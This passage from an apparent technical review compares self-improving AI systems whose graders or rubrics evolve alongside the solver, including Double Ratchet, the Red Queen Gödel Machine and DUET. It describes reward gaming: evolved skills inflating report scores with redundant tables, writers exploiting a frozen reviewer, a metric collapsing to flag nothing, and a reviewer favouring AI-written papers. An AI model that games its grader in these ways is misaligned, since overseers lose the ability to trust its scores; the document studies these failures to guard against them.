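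### Changing the rubric and nothing else

Comparing whole systems mixes the effect of better rubrics with the effects of everything else that differs. Regrading the same answers with a different rubric, as in the two-by-two split, isolates the rubric's effect on the score. Measuring its effect on what the solver learns requires training the same solver twice, once with each rubric.

Tian and colleagues did this with a simpler version of RARE, in which all requests for one type of video share a rubric and GPT-5.4 revises it from time to time. At the first accepted revision, they copied the solver and continued training in two branches, one with the old rubric and one with the new. The branches had the same starting weights, optimizer state, random state and order of training data, and neither rubric changed again. Every five steps, they scored both branches on the full test set with the twelve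 fixed measures.

The branch with the new rubric led by 0.12 points after 5 steps and by 0.79 after 20, averaged over the three types of video, and it finished ahead in all three. An easier rubric can't explain the lead, because the final score didn't use either branch's own rubric.

The effect is small and is based on one revision for each type of video. The researchers don't estimate how much two branches might differ by chance. GPT-5.4 again both wrote the revisions and graded the results, without a second judge. The experiment also leaves open whether the criterion-by-criterion replacements, which produced the largest overall gain, would pass the same test. Even so, the design is right, and it needs only 20 extra steps per branch.

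In a related experiment, *MetaRubric* retrained the solver from the beginning on the final rubric alone, which recovered only 5.0% of the gain in one comparison and 20.7% in another. One possible reason is that criteria written for an advanced solver are too hard for a solver that is just starting to train. If all its answers fail the criteria, it has nothing to learn from.

EvoLM's results suggest the opposite. Li and colleagues froze the finished rubric generator and used it to train two new solvers. Qwen3-4B averaged 65.2, compared with 64.4 under GPT-4.1's rubrics, and Llama-3.1-8B averaged 46.9, compared with 45.7. Llama reached only 43.8 when it trained together with its own rubric generator, so for that model, a good generator from elsewhere worked better than one that adapted to it. EvoLM's generator writes a new rubric for every question, which may be why it still worked for a solver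 just starting to train.

### Are the solver's own answers an independent standard?

Rewarding a rubric writer for the gap between the scores of better and worse answers removes the incentive to make rubrics easy. But it doesn't provide a measure of quality independent of the solver and rubric writer, because temporal contrast counts an answer as better only because it is more recent.

That assumption can fail. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a solver with a weak judge, the solver's medical answers improved for about 250 iterations and then got worse. If temporal contrast had supplied the pairs in that run, it would have labeled the worse answers as better once the decline began, and the generator would have been rewarded for criteria that favored them.

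Harmless habits can enter the rubric the same way. If recent headache answers open with a friendly greeting and older ones don't, the criterion "opens with a friendly greeting" produces the same gap of 0.23 as the ulcer warning did. The solver then earns points for greeting people and does so more often, so the generator keeps being rewarded for the criterion. Once the answers from 20 to 100 steps ago contain greetings too, the gap closes and the generator has to find another difference, which may not matter any more than the greeting did.

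The two other kinds of pair are only partly independent. One kind compares an answer to the real question with an answer to a guessed one. The answer to the real question is usually better, whatever direction training has taken, but these pairs mostly teach the generator to check relevance. The other kind compares answers written with and without the rubric. These pairs are more circular because they reward any criterion the solver can follow when it sees it, including an instruction to say hello. The choice made little difference to EvoLM, whose solver averaged 68.6 with either of these kinds and 69.3 with temporal contrast.

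The frozen judge provides some stability because it can't drift along with the solver, but the generator may learn what that particular judge responds to. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, EvoLM's training raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 39.7% to 62.4%. With Mistral-7B, from another company, accuracy fell from 30.1% to 28.7%, although it rose on a second test, JudgeBench. The generator therefore probably learned, in part, how to write for Qwen models.

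EvoLM shows that a solver can train on its own answers for 500 steps without obvious damage on outside benchmarks, but nobody seems to have measured whether its pairs were right. On mathematics and coding problems with known answers, a developer could count how often the newer answer is correct and the older one wrong, and how often the reverse is true. If the second count caught up with the first, the pairs would no longer carry information about correctness, but the generator's reward could still keep rising.

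## Double Ratchet: a metric built from small detectors and checked against reference items

EvoLM's rubric generator learns from pairs of answers that nobody has labeled, so its rewards can keep rising after the pairs stop being informative. A few trusted labels would guard against that, and collecting them would take little work if ten were enough. *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Double Ratchet, a system that simultaneously improves an agent and the metric that scores it. The system checks the metric against ten reference items with trusted verdicts.

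### The metric loop

Double Ratchet's metric replaces both the rubric and the judge. It consists of small *detectors*, each of which checks an output for one drawback. In the headache example, one detector might flag answers that leave out the maximum daily amount, and another might flag answers that give a dose but no interval between doses. The simplest metric built from these two detectors passes an answer if neither flags it. A developer can see which detector flagged an answer, so it is easier to tell why the answer failed than with a judge that returns only a score.

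*AutoLibra* (Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues, 2026) turns people's complaints, such as "If you find that the button is disabled, don't click it again," into metrics for particular behaviors. Double Ratchet instead uses an evolutionary search to create, revise and retire detectors and to try different combinations of them.

The search trains the metric to agree with the verdicts on the ten reference items. Many metrics can fit ten verdicts equally well, so the search also favors metrics that match the consensus on unlabeled outputs. An audit then compares the metric with a held-out anchor, which the metric loop never reads.

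Consensus can make a metric more stable, but it can't correct an error that most voters share. *Dual Consensus* (2026) addresses this problem in models that train on their own majority answers. It scores each answer by the harmonic mean of two frequencies, which are how often the original model gives that answer and how often a second version does after an unlearning step. An answer with frequencies of 60% and 10% scores 0.17, while one with 30% and 40% scores 0.34 and replaces the original majority answer. This helps only if the second version doesn't make the same mistake.

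The held-out anchor has a different function from the ten reference items. *Who Drifted* (2026), which deals with commercial judges that change without notice, defines an anchor set as fixed items with frozen human labels that stay out of calibration, so only a change in the judge can move its scores on them. The ten reference items can't provide that kind of check on the finished metric because the search fitted the metric to them.

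### The skill loop

The other half of Double Ratchet improves the agent by changing its library of skills. The same team, at Amazon Web Services and the bank HSBC, had described such a loop two months earlier in *Ratchet* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), which used real code tests instead of an evolved metric. Double Ratchet's settings may differ, but the earlier system shows how the skills depend on whatever grades them.

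In Ratchet, a skill is a short note about one kind of problem, and the library holds up to 50. (DecoEvo's solver has a single document instead.) A frozen model, Claude Opus 4.7, plays every role except that of grader. For each programming task, it chooses one skill or none and writes a solution, which the tests pass or fail. It then labels each failure on the training tasks by its pattern, and when at least three failures share a pattern, it can write a new skill to prevent them. Ratchet also keeps a record for each skill:

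$$\hat{c} = \frac{\text{successes} - \text{failures}}{\text{trials}}$$

After at least 100 trials, it retires any skill whose $\hat{c}$ is −0.10 or lower, which means a pass rate of 45% or less.

The researchers tested Ratchet on 100 difficult tasks from MBPP+, a set of short Python problems, and held out 40 from skill writing. Over 100 rounds, the pass rate on those 40 rose from 25.8% to an average of 58.4% in the last ten rounds. The table compares the full system with altered versions by the change in pass rate from the first ten rounds to the last ten.

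| Version | Gain in points | Active skills at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 32.8 | 50 |
| No guidance on how to write skills | 18.7 | 50 |
| Always uses the closest-matching skill | 7.7 | 42 |
| Writes skills but never uses them | 0.2 | 42 |
| Retires skills after 20 trials, at a stricter threshold | −1.9 | 2 |

Retiring skills early wiped out the gain. *Library Drift* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a workshop version of the same work, calls this active harm, but the 1.9-point difference is less than one task out of 40. The library's collapse is clearer, with only two skills left by round 30, though the pass rate declined gradually.

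The retirement rule depends on the level of the scores as well as their order. Suppose a skill raises the pass rate on its tasks from 26% to 40%. Although the skill helps, its $\hat{c}$ is −0.20, so Ratchet retires it. Shahidi and colleagues found an 11.5-point gap between two graders' average scores. If a more lenient grader raised all pass rates by that much, the same skill would pass 51.5% of the time and Ratchet would keep it. An evolved metric can therefore rank outputs correctly and still make the loop keep or discard the wrong skills, unless the developer adjusts the threshold to the new metric.

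### What "88 to 110%" compares

Zhang and colleagues tested Double Ratchet on MBPP+, on Spider 2.0-Snow, in which a model writes database queries to answer business questions, and on report writing without reference reports. They report that it retained 88% to 110% of the held-out *lift*, the improvement on tasks kept out of the loop. The comparison is with the same skill loop guided by ground truth or, where none exists, by the best available rubric. Write $A_0$ for the score before any skills, $A_{\text{metric}}$ for the score with skills selected by the evolved metric, and $A_{\text{truth}}$ for the score with skills selected by the better standard:

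$$\text{share retained} = \frac{A_{\text{metric}} - A_0}{A_{\text{truth}} - A_0}$$

Ratchet's score rose from 25.8% to 58.4% under real tests, a lift of 32.6 points. Starting from the same score, a loop with an evolved metric would reach 54.5% if it retained 88% of that lift, and 61.7% if it retained 110%.

Held-out tasks matter here because skills often work better on the tasks that produced them than on new ones. *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (2026) examined 36 sets of skills from existing methods. Of the 21 sets that improved results on their training tasks, 16 improved results less on the held-out tasks, including three that brought no improvement there.

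A share above 100% doesn't necessarily mean that the evolved metric was better than ground truth. Ratchet's gain varied between its three runs with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. If two loops each gained about 33 points and varied that much, the ratio between a single run of each would have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. The ratio also doesn't show the size of the gain. If the gain under ground truth were only 4 points, shares of 88% and 110% would represent gains less than one point apart.

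The ground truth for the database task is doubtful. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) reports annotation errors in 62.8% of Spider 2.0-Snow's examples, down from 66.1% before the benchmark's maintainers corrected some of them. A loop guided by those annotations may have learned from wrong answers, so matching that loop's results is less of an achievement than it would be if the annotations were correct.

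The code result is the most convincing of the three, because tests can check the finished programs without using the evolved metric. Report writing is closest to the situation Double Ratchet is meant for, but there the comparison relies on another rubric, which may have faults of its own.

### How an empty metric can look successful

Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones protect the metric. When they removed the anchor guards, which hold the metric to trusted items, the metric collapsed into a vacuous detector that can't tell good outputs from bad. Removing lifecycle management, which revises and retires parts of the metric, did not cause a collapse.

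A search could favor an empty metric. Suppose a physician has labeled ten answers about headaches, five good and five bad. Another 100 answers are unlabeled, and most candidate metrics flag 20 of them.

| Metric | Correct on labeled answers | Agrees with majority on unlabeled answers | Solver's pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags a missing maximum daily amount | 9 of 10 | 75 of 100 | 65% |
| Flags nothing | 5 of 10 | 80 of 100 | 100% |

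The labels are the only evidence against the empty metric, which looks better on both of the other measures. If the search starts to favor metrics like it, the majority also flags fewer answers, and the agreement rises toward 100.

Even labels don't reveal the problem if nearly all of them are the same. With nine good answers and one bad, the empty metric, which passes every answer, would be right nine times out of ten. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore recommends accepting a judge based on its chance-corrected, rather than raw, agreement with experts. A metric that always gives the same verdict scores zero on such a measure, however many good answers the set contains.

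The skill loop would not reveal the collapse either. Under Ratchet's rules, a metric that flags nothing produces no failures, so nothing prompts the model to write new skills. Every skill used has a perfect record, so the retirement rule never removes one. The library stops changing and the internal score stays at 100%, as they would if the solver had mastered the task. A metric that flags everything is equally uninformative, but a developer would notice a score of zero.

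A detector may stop firing because the solver has stopped making that mistake, so counting how often each detector fires isn't enough to tell whether the detector itself has changed. Regrading old answers helps here too, because a detector that now passes old answers without a maximum dose must have changed.

A limit on pass rates, like the one Shahidi and colleagues use, would also catch a metric that flags nothing. But a nearly useless metric can still give varied scores. They tested a grader that looked only at a patch's length, and its ranking of coding agents had a correlation of 0.18 with their expected order, compared with 0.91 for the real grader. (The measure is Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.)

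Lifecycle management may still be useful despite the ablation result, because a metric can avoid collapse and still become less accurate. In Ratchet, how the system wrote and retired skills made a large difference, but every version in that study used real tests as its grader. Lifecycle management could help there because the tests gave reliable evidence about which skills worked. A metric loop without labels has no such evidence for deciding what to keep.

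### What ten reference items can support

Ten well-chosen items are enough to detect an empty metric. If five are good and five are bad, a metric that flags nothing gets five right. A metric with 90% accuracy would get five or fewer right less than once in 500 tries.

However, ten reference items are far too few to measure accuracy. A metric that is right 75% of the time has about a one-in-four chance of getting at least nine of the ten right. Even with a perfect score, the 95% confidence interval for the metric's accuracy runs from 69% to 100%.

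Those figures apply to a metric chosen before anyone sees its results. Searching through many metrics makes a high score by chance more likely. A metric that flips a coin for each verdict has about a 1% chance of getting at least nine of the ten reference items right, but if the search tries 100 such metrics independently, the chance that at least one does so is 66%. Good agreement on those items is therefore weak evidence once the search has selected for it, so the metric also needs to be checked against the held-out anchor. Even that anchor loses its value if a developer keeps revising the metric until it passes the audit.

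A random sample of ten items also has a 60% chance of containing no example of a fault that occurs in 5% of outputs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends having enough labeled cases from every important score band, task type and outcome. Even without score bands, ten items spread over two outcomes and three task types average fewer than two per combination.

Research on another kind of detector suggests that ten examples work better for a narrow task than for a broad one. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested a detector that needs only a few labeled pairs to calibrate. Within one domain, the choice of ten pairs made little difference. The paper also tested the detector on a data source it had not been calibrated on, using AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Calibrating on ten pairs drawn from all the other sources together gave 0.556, barely better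 than guessing. Calibrating on ten pairs from each of those sources, about 100 in total, gave 0.707.

Zhang and colleagues' results on code are better evidence for their metric than its agreement with ten items could be, because the skills selected with the metric worked on new tasks. Ten labels may have been enough for code because the language model already proposed sensible detectors, and the labels were needed only to help choose among them. This would work less well in a field where the model is weak.

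### The reports that gamed the rubric

In the report-writing experiment, the evolved skills gamed the rubric, raising the score without making the reports correspondingly better. A judge outside the loop caught the problem, and a single detector fixed it. A task-aware judge then preferred the evolved reports to the pre-evolution ones in 77% of decided pairs.

Suppose a rubric rewards reports for supporting their claims with figures. A skill might then have the agent put a table in every section, even if the table only repeats the text. A new detector for redundant tables would remove the reward for them. The developer could leave the other detectors alone and regrade the stored reports to see which scores changed. That is easier than correcting an opaque judge, where a new instruction may affect many verdicts.

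Anchors are poorly suited to catching this kind of gaming. Their items are fixed, so a set labeled before anyone had thought of adding pointless tables contains no examples of the trick. The metric can keep agreeing with every label while giving high scores to a new kind of bad report. A developer could reduce this risk by periodically having people label some of the latest outputs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* likewise recommends that experts apply their categories to fresh cases when a team rebuilds a grader.

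The 77% win rate is encouraging, but how reliable it is depends on how many pairs the judge decided. With 10 wins in 13 decided pairs, the 95% confidence interval would run from 46% to 95%, which includes an even split. With 77 wins in 100, it would run from about 68% to 85%. The percentage also leaves out undecided pairs. If the judge couldn't decide 40 pairs out of 100, winning 77% of the rest would mean about 46 wins, 14 losses and 40 ties. The comparison with the agent's earlier reports shows that the agent improved, but not that the repaired metric was as good as a human evaluator.

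The skills had not evolved to score well with the outer judges, so those judges were independent in the way that matters most for catching gaming. But once a judge's finding leads to a repair, that judge has influenced the metric and is a less independent check on the next version. If a developer brings in another judge to avoid this, both judges should compare the reports from before and after the repair. Otherwise, the developer could mistake a change of judge for better reports.

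Judges outside the loop may also miss the same problems as the models inside it, a weakness that also limits DecoEvo's audits. *Grading the Grader* (2026), a study of 153 data-analysis tasks, recommends checking every automatic metric against human labels on a representative sample and publishing that check with the metric. For Double Ratchet's reports, the most useful human check would be a blind comparison by people who need such reports for their work, including the pairs on which the judge was undecided.

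## The Red Queen Gödel Machine: freezing the grader and erasing old scores

If a grader changes during a run, as Double Ratchet's metric does, scores from the old and new versions can end up in the same average. The Red Queen Gödel Machine avoids this by changing its grader only at scheduled checkpoints and deleting every score that depended on the old one. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues first described the system in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* in June 2026 and have since revised the paper. The team includes researchers from the University of Cambridge, NVIDIA and the Cambridge spin-out Flower Labs.

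A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Working versions test each change instead of requiring a proof, and build on the changes that score well. "Red Queen" refers to a 1973 hypothesis in biology that species must keep adapting because their competitors do.

### A family tree of agents

The system keeps its agents in a tree. Each entry is a folder of code for several roles, such as writing scientific papers and reviewing them. The folder also holds a *meta-agent* that can edit everything in it, including its own code. The language model behind these roles does not change during a run. In the paper and proof experiments, it is GPT-5.5 at its low reasoning setting.

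At each step, the system either adds an entry, by having a meta-agent edit a copy of an existing one, or tests an entry on one task and records a pass or a fail. A run includes 12,288 tests. To decide which entries deserve more edits and tests, the system pools each entry's results with those of all its descendants:

$$\text{pooled rate}(a) = \frac{\text{passes in } C(a)}{\text{passes in } C(a) + \text{failures in } C(a)}$$

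Here $C(a)$ consists of entry $a$ and all its descendants. An edit that doesn't help immediately can still earn credit if later edits build on it.

Software tests decide whether a coder passes, but a paper writer passes only if the reviewer accepts its paper, so the search favors whatever the reviewer accepts. In one control run with a smaller model, the reviewer never changed, and by the end it accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers.

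### Choosing a new grader

The grader stays frozen between checkpoints, which come after 1, 2, 4, 8 tests and so on. At each checkpoint, the system compares the current grader with challengers from elsewhere in the tree by scoring them all on an anchor. The anchor is conference decisions for paper reviewers, human marks for proof graders, and past decisions to accept or reject code changes for code reviewers.

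The comparison uses a cautious estimate of each grader's accuracy instead of its raw accuracy. If a grader gets $S$ anchor items right and $F$ wrong, its score is the 5th percentile of a Beta distribution with parameters $1+S$ and $1+F$. If all accuracies are assumed equally likely beforehand, there is a 95% chance that the grader's true accuracy is higher than this score.

| Anchor items correct | Raw accuracy | Cautious estimate |
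|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 61% |
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 62% |
| 40 of 50 | 80% | 69% |

A challenger with a short lucky streak therefore can't displace a grader with a long, good record. But the rule doesn't guarantee that a challenger wins only when we can be fairly sure it is statistically better, although Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) claim this in *who evaluates the evaluator*, their blog post on the system. By these figures, a challenger with 40 of 50 correct would replace an equally accurate current grader with 16 of 20, just because the challenger has taken more tests.

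The rule also doesn't guarantee a stricter grader, because the anchor rewards accuracy and a more accurate grader may be more lenient. In the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), a news article about the project, Iacob says that the evaluation gets harder as the agent gets better. But the best proof grader in the experiments succeeded largely because of an edit telling it not to mark down terse or compressed proofs, which reversed its ancestor's conservative approach. Some agents' scores could therefore rise after a grader is replaced, without any change in their work. Agreement with human marks suggests that such a rise is a correction, at least on proofs like those in the anchor.

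### Deleting the old grader's scores

Suppose a writer passes 18 of 20 tests (90%) under the old reviewer and 9 of 20 (45%) under the new one. Pooling the results gives 27 of 40, or 67.5%, which is not the writer's pass rate under either reviewer.

Pooling can also rank agents in the wrong order. A second writer, created after the replacement, passes 12 of 20 tests under the new reviewer. Its 60% pass rate beats the first writer's 45% under the same reviewer, but the first writer still ranks higher because its pooled rate is 67.5%. The first writer would need another 20 tests at its current rate to bring its pooled rate down to 60%. Meanwhile, the search would keep editing the weaker writer's descendants.

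The Red Queen Gödel Machine deletes the 18 of 20 and counts only the 9 of 20. Each record lists the graders that affected it, so the system can delete selectively. Replacing a paper reviewer removes the scores it gave to writers, but not the reviewers' own results on conference papers. The system may also keep the papers, so the new reviewer can regrade them without the writers having to write them again. The system regrades an entry's papers only when the search returns to that entry, so it doesn't run tests on abandoned branches.

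The doubling schedule limits how much work the deletions cause. The checkpoint after 8,192 tests can invalidate at most 8,192 scores, the one before it at most 4,096, and so on. All the checkpoints in a run of 12,288 tests can invalidate at most 16,383 scores in total. If the grader could change after every test, the limit would be about 75 million. But later graders stay in place for a long time. The reviewer can't be replaced during the last 4,096 tests, even if the writers learn to exploit it.

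Iacob and colleagues tested deleting the old scores against a control that kept them. They compared the ranking of agents before and after each replacement of the reviewer, using a rank correlation that is 1 when the order doesn't change. In the control, the correlation stayed at 0.90 or above, so the new reviewer had little influence on the search. With deletion, it settled well below 1.

Part of that reshuffling may be noise, because deleting many of the scores and collecting new ones would change a ranking even if the reviewer stayed the same. A control that deleted the scores but kept the same reviewer would show how much of the reshuffling is noise. Deletion also didn't clearly produce better reviewers. Their accuracy on the anchor was 95.0% with deletion and 92.9% without it, each with a margin of error of more than 10 points. The arithmetic of the 27 out of 40 is a stronger argument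 for deletion than these results.

Deleting old scores also lets the researchers apply existing theory. Within one period, every remaining score comes from the same standard, so mathematical results about searches with a fixed target still hold. These results don't extend across the whole run, and they fail even within a period if a provider updates a model without notice.

### Which agents can be compared across periods

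After deletion, scores within a period are comparable, but scores from different periods may not be. It depends on what decides a pass:

| Role | Decides a pass during the search | Comparable across periods? |
|---|---|---|
| Coder | Software tests | Yes |
| Code reviewer | Past decisions on code changes | Yes |
| Paper reviewer | Conference decisions | Yes |
| Proof grader | Human marks | Yes |
| Paper writer | The current paper reviewer | No |
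| Prover | The current proof grader | No |

The best writer of one period could have a 60% acceptance rate and still be better than the previous period's best writer, who had 90%. The system's records can identify the best coder or reviewer of a whole run, but not the best writer or prover. For these roles, Iacob and colleagues selected a winner from each period and then had one fixed panel grade the winners' work, so the comparison depends on who is on the panel.

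### Small leads in coding

Coding again provides the cleanest evidence, because software tests decide the final result. The baseline is a *fixed-grader search*, which explores the tree in the same way but never changes its grader. In coding, it grades with the software tests alone.

On DeepSWE, a benchmark of software tasks rewritten so that models can't have memorized them, the Red Queen Gödel Machine's best coder passed 23 tasks (82.1%) and the best coder from the fixed-grader search passed 21 (75.0%). The gap is only two tasks because the benchmark had only 28 held-out tasks. Both coders ran at the low reasoning setting. At the medium setting they passed 24 and 22, and at the high setting 24 and 23.

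Even that may not be due to the evolving reviewer. According to Iacob and colleagues, every code reviewer before the last one gave the search almost no signal, and the search had already created the winning coder when the last one took over. The two-role setup could have helped in another way: 83% of the code edits changed parts that both roles used, so an edit made to improve the reviewer might also have improved the coder. The search also used more tokens to reach its winner, 587 million compared with 429 million.

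The lead is even smaller on Polyglot, an older coding benchmark, where the system solved 119 of 166 tasks and its rival solved 116, though the system needed fewer tokens there to overtake its rival. Two lineages reached 119. The largest improvement in one of them was a fix that kept stray installation files and unsafe links out of the submitted code, which has little to do with grading.

### The same papers, accepted at 2% or 81%

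The largest gains were in paper writing. Each writer produced 100 papers, and four reviewers decided whether to accept each one. The first reviewer is a fixed prompt from Sakana AI, based on a conference's review form. The second comes from HyperAgents, an earlier self-improving system, and the third from a fixed-grader search that rewarded reviewers only for agreeing with conference decisions. The fourth is the Red Queen Gödel Machine's own reviewer.

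| Writer | Search tokens | Sakana | HyperAgents | Fixed search | Own reviewer | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-grader search | 42.5M | 1% | 12% | 64% | 10% | 21.8% |
| Red Queen, similar cost | 44.6M | 2% | 43% | 81% | 29% | 38.8% |
| Red Queen, best found | 221.8M | 5% | 40% | 86% | 31% | 40.5% |

The mean acceptance rate of 38.8% is a poor measure of how good the papers are, because one reviewer accepted 2% of the same 100 papers that another accepted at 81%. The ranking of the writers is more informative, since all four reviewers accepted more papers from both Red Queen writers than from the fixed-grader writer. Without the system's own reviewer, the means at similar cost are 42.0% and 25.7%, so most of the Red Queen lead remains.

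These figures also show why a system can't convert old scores to a new standard with a single adjustment. The fixed-search reviewer accepted 52 more of the first writer's papers than the HyperAgents reviewer did, but only 38 more of the second writer's.

However, the fixed-grader writer's only grader during its search was the Sakana reviewer, which accepted 1% of its final papers and so gave the search little useful feedback. The experiment therefore compares a changing reviewer with an unusually harsh fixed one. I would want to see a writer trained against a better frozen reviewer, such as the one from the fixed search, before crediting the gain to replacing the reviewer.

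It is also unclear what the reviewers were rewarding. The writers worked from the titles and abstracts of existing papers and, as the setup is described, ran no experiments. A reviewer could judge whether the results sounded plausible, but not whether they were true. Some edits in the best writer's lineage raised the target length or fixed formatting that had kept the reviewer from seeing finished papers. All the writers and all four reviewers ran on GPT-5.5, and no human expert read the papers.

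### A prover whose lead depends on its own grader

Iacob and colleagues gave each prover 20 Olympiad problems and had three graders mark the proofs out of 7. One grader came from the Red Queen search. The table also includes a static prover, a pipeline that people designed for Olympiad problems.

| Prover | Search tokens | Mean, three graders | Mean without the system's own grader |
|---|---|---|---|
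| Static | none | 4.07 | 4.08 |
| Fixed-grader search | 21.5M | 3.73 | 3.60 |
| Red Queen, earlier | 37.9M | 3.73 | 3.63 |
| Red Queen, best found | 88.0M | 4.33 | 4.03 |

At what the researchers treat as equal cost, the system did no better than the fixed-grader search. Its best prover came later and scored 0.26 points higher than the static one, but each mean has a standard error of about 0.4. The lead disappears when the system's own grader is excluded. That grader gave full marks to 12 of the best prover's 20 proofs, while the other two gave full marks to 8 and 9. All three gave full marks to 11 of the static prover's proofs.

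This pattern fits co-adaptation, but it would also appear if the system's own grader were right and the others were too strict. That may be the case, since the system's grader agreed with human marks more often than the others did on a separate set of proofs. People could settle the question by marking the 20 proofs.

A further experiment, using NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, tests the effect of replacing the grader more directly. The full system's best prover scored 3.60 (95% interval 2.55 to 4.67), and the best prover from a version that never replaced its grader scored 2.64 (1.74 to 3.55). These intervals overlap considerably. The two systems' graders agreed exactly with human marks on 67.3% and 56.0% of 548 proofs, respectively, again with overlapping intervals. On this evidence, replacing the grader probably helps, but 20 problems are too few to show by how much.

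### Correcting a reviewer that favored AI-written papers

Like Double Ratchet's anchor, the paper reviewers' anchor can't reveal faults on kinds of work that it doesn't contain, and people wrote all of its conference papers. The reviewer from the fixed search agreed with 88 of 100 held-out conference decisions, more than any other reviewer in the study. It accepted 45% of those papers, but between 64% and 86% of the papers from the three AI writers.

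Iacob and colleagues attribute this to self-preference. A higher rate doesn't prove bias, because the AI-written papers could have been better. That seems unlikely for papers written from abstracts without new experiments, but nobody has had experts compare them.

The researchers used a checkpoint to correct the problem. When a new reviewer takes over, the system collects AI-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted. In the next period, it rewards reviewers for rejecting them. The score it uses to choose a reviewer becomes

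$$Q = \tfrac{1}{2}p_+ + \tfrac{1}{4}p_- + \tfrac{1}{4}r$$

where $p_+$ is the share of conference-accepted papers that the reviewer accepts, $p_-$ is the share of conference-rejected papers that it rejects, and $r$ is the share of the collected AI-written papers that it rejects. (The system applies the cautious estimate to each part.) With invented figures, four reviewers would score as follows:

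| Reviewer | $p_+$ | $p_-$ | $r$ | $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient to AI | 90% | 86% | 20% | 0.715 |
| Stricter | 76% | 84% | 70% | 0.765 |
| Rejects everything | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.500 |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.500 |

If only conference papers counted, in equal halves, the lenient reviewer would win 0.88 to 0.80. Including the AI-written papers reverses the order. A reviewer can't win by rejecting everything, because half of the score depends on accepting good papers.

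Under the new objective, the search selected a stricter reviewer descended from an early entry. That entry already had instructions to require a clear contribution, sound methods and claims supported by evidence, and not to be "swayed by fluent writing alone". The selected reviewer accepts 32% of human-written papers, and 29% and 31% of papers from the two Red Queen writers.

The correction made the reviewer somewhat less accurate. The new reviewer agreed with 80% of the conference decisions, compared with 84% for the reviewer it replaced and 88% for the one from the fixed search. It was also stricter with human-written papers, accepting 32 out of 100 where its predecessor had accepted 42. If the only change was that it rejected ten papers its predecessor had accepted, the conferences had accepted seven of those ten.

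The nearly equal acceptance rates for human authors and the Red Queen writers depend on the papers as well as the reviewer. The same reviewer accepted only 10% of the papers from the fixed-grader writer, less than a third of its rate for human authors. Those papers may have been worse. If so, the nearly equal rates reflect what the Red Queen writers had learned to produce as much as the reviewer's fairness. Equal rates would be the right target only if the two groups of papers were equally good.

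The collected papers have the same weakness as evidence. A paper counts as a mistake because an AI wrote it and the old reviewer accepted it, though no person has found anything wrong with it. A reviewer therefore loses points for accepting a good AI-written paper. Experts could estimate how often the correction penalizes the right verdict by reading even a sample of the papers.

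## DUET: a solver and grader that improved together

DUET rewrites its grader every other round and, unlike the Red Queen Gödel Machine, doesn't test a new grader on an anchor before using it. Even so, its solvers improved on all four benchmarks in the main experiments, according to evaluators outside the loop. Gao and colleagues, at the University of Virginia and Microsoft, released the system in October 2026. (This is not the Gao who studied reward models.)

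### Alternating rounds and limited edits

DUET's solver and grader are both agents with tools. On a spreadsheet task, the solver edits an Excel workbook. The grader opens the result, recomputes values, and returns a score and a written critique. Both agents run on Claude Opus 4.8 in the main experiments. DUET changes only the agents' system prompts, the standing instructions that each agent reads before a task. These prompts start empty, except for a short protocol that the solver needs on one benchmark. The first grader therefore has no rubric, reference answers or grading advice.

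In each round, the solver attempts four or eight training tasks and the grader marks the results. An update agent then reads the critiques, the run logs and the files themselves. It rewrites the grader's prompt in odd rounds and the solver's in even rounds.

As in SkillOpt, a budget limits the number of edits in each rewrite. The budget falls from four edits to two over the run. Any unbroken block of changed text counts as one edit, whether it is a phrase or a whole section. If a rewrite goes over budget, the update agent gets one chance to shorten it, and DUET then accepts up to twice the budget. The first rewrite of each prompt has no limit.

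### What alternation can attribute

Gao and colleagues alternate between the two prompts partly because, if both changed at once, a change in score could come from either. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a rubric generator and a judge on answers with preference labels. They also hold one fixed while the other learns, but they do so because training is unstable when both change at once.

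In DUET, alternation isolates the effect of a single rewrite only when the solver attempts the same task in two adjacent rounds. The Finance Agent Benchmark has 20 training tasks and a batch size of eight, so early in a run each task comes back after two or three rounds. By then, both prompts may have changed, so a higher score on the second attempt could come from the solver, the grader or luck. DUET stores the first attempt and could regrade it with the new grader to measure the grader's share of the gain, but the procedure doesn't include this step. It could also measure luck by running the unchanged solver and grader again. *Trace Evolution Bench* (2026), a benchmark for self-improving agents, includes this kind of control because a gain measured from one starting run may be only noise.

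DUET's task selector has the same ambiguity. After every task has run twice, the selector favors tasks whose scores have recently changed, using

$$u_i = \mu_i + \sqrt{\frac{c\,\log(\min\{t-1,\,W\})}{N_i}}$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the average size of the change in task $i$'s score between consecutive attempts, over the last $W$ rounds. $N_i$ is the number of changes in that window, $t$ is the current round and $c$ is 0.01. The second term favors tasks with few recent attempts. With a window of ten rounds, it adds 0.15 for a task with one recent score change and 0.08 for a task with four.

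A large $\mu_i$ doesn't show whether the solver or the grader changed. This does little harm when the aim is to find tasks worth examining, and the formula ignores the direction of the change, so it gives no advantage to a more lenient grader. But the formula may waste rounds on tasks that the grader scores erratically.

### Scores from outside the loop

The four benchmarks cover financial research, customer service (τ²-Bench), professional tasks that produce a workbook (part of GDPval), and edits to existing workbooks (SpreadsheetBench). The final scoring doesn't use DUET's learned grader. For SpreadsheetBench, a program compares cells with those in a reference workbook. τ²-Bench has its own success checks, and language models judge the financial research and GDPval tasks.

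Gao and colleagues compared DUET with SkillOpt and with GEPA, another prompt optimizer, both of which keep the grader fixed. They also ran a version in which each method had the benchmark's own evaluator during training and DUET changed only the solver.

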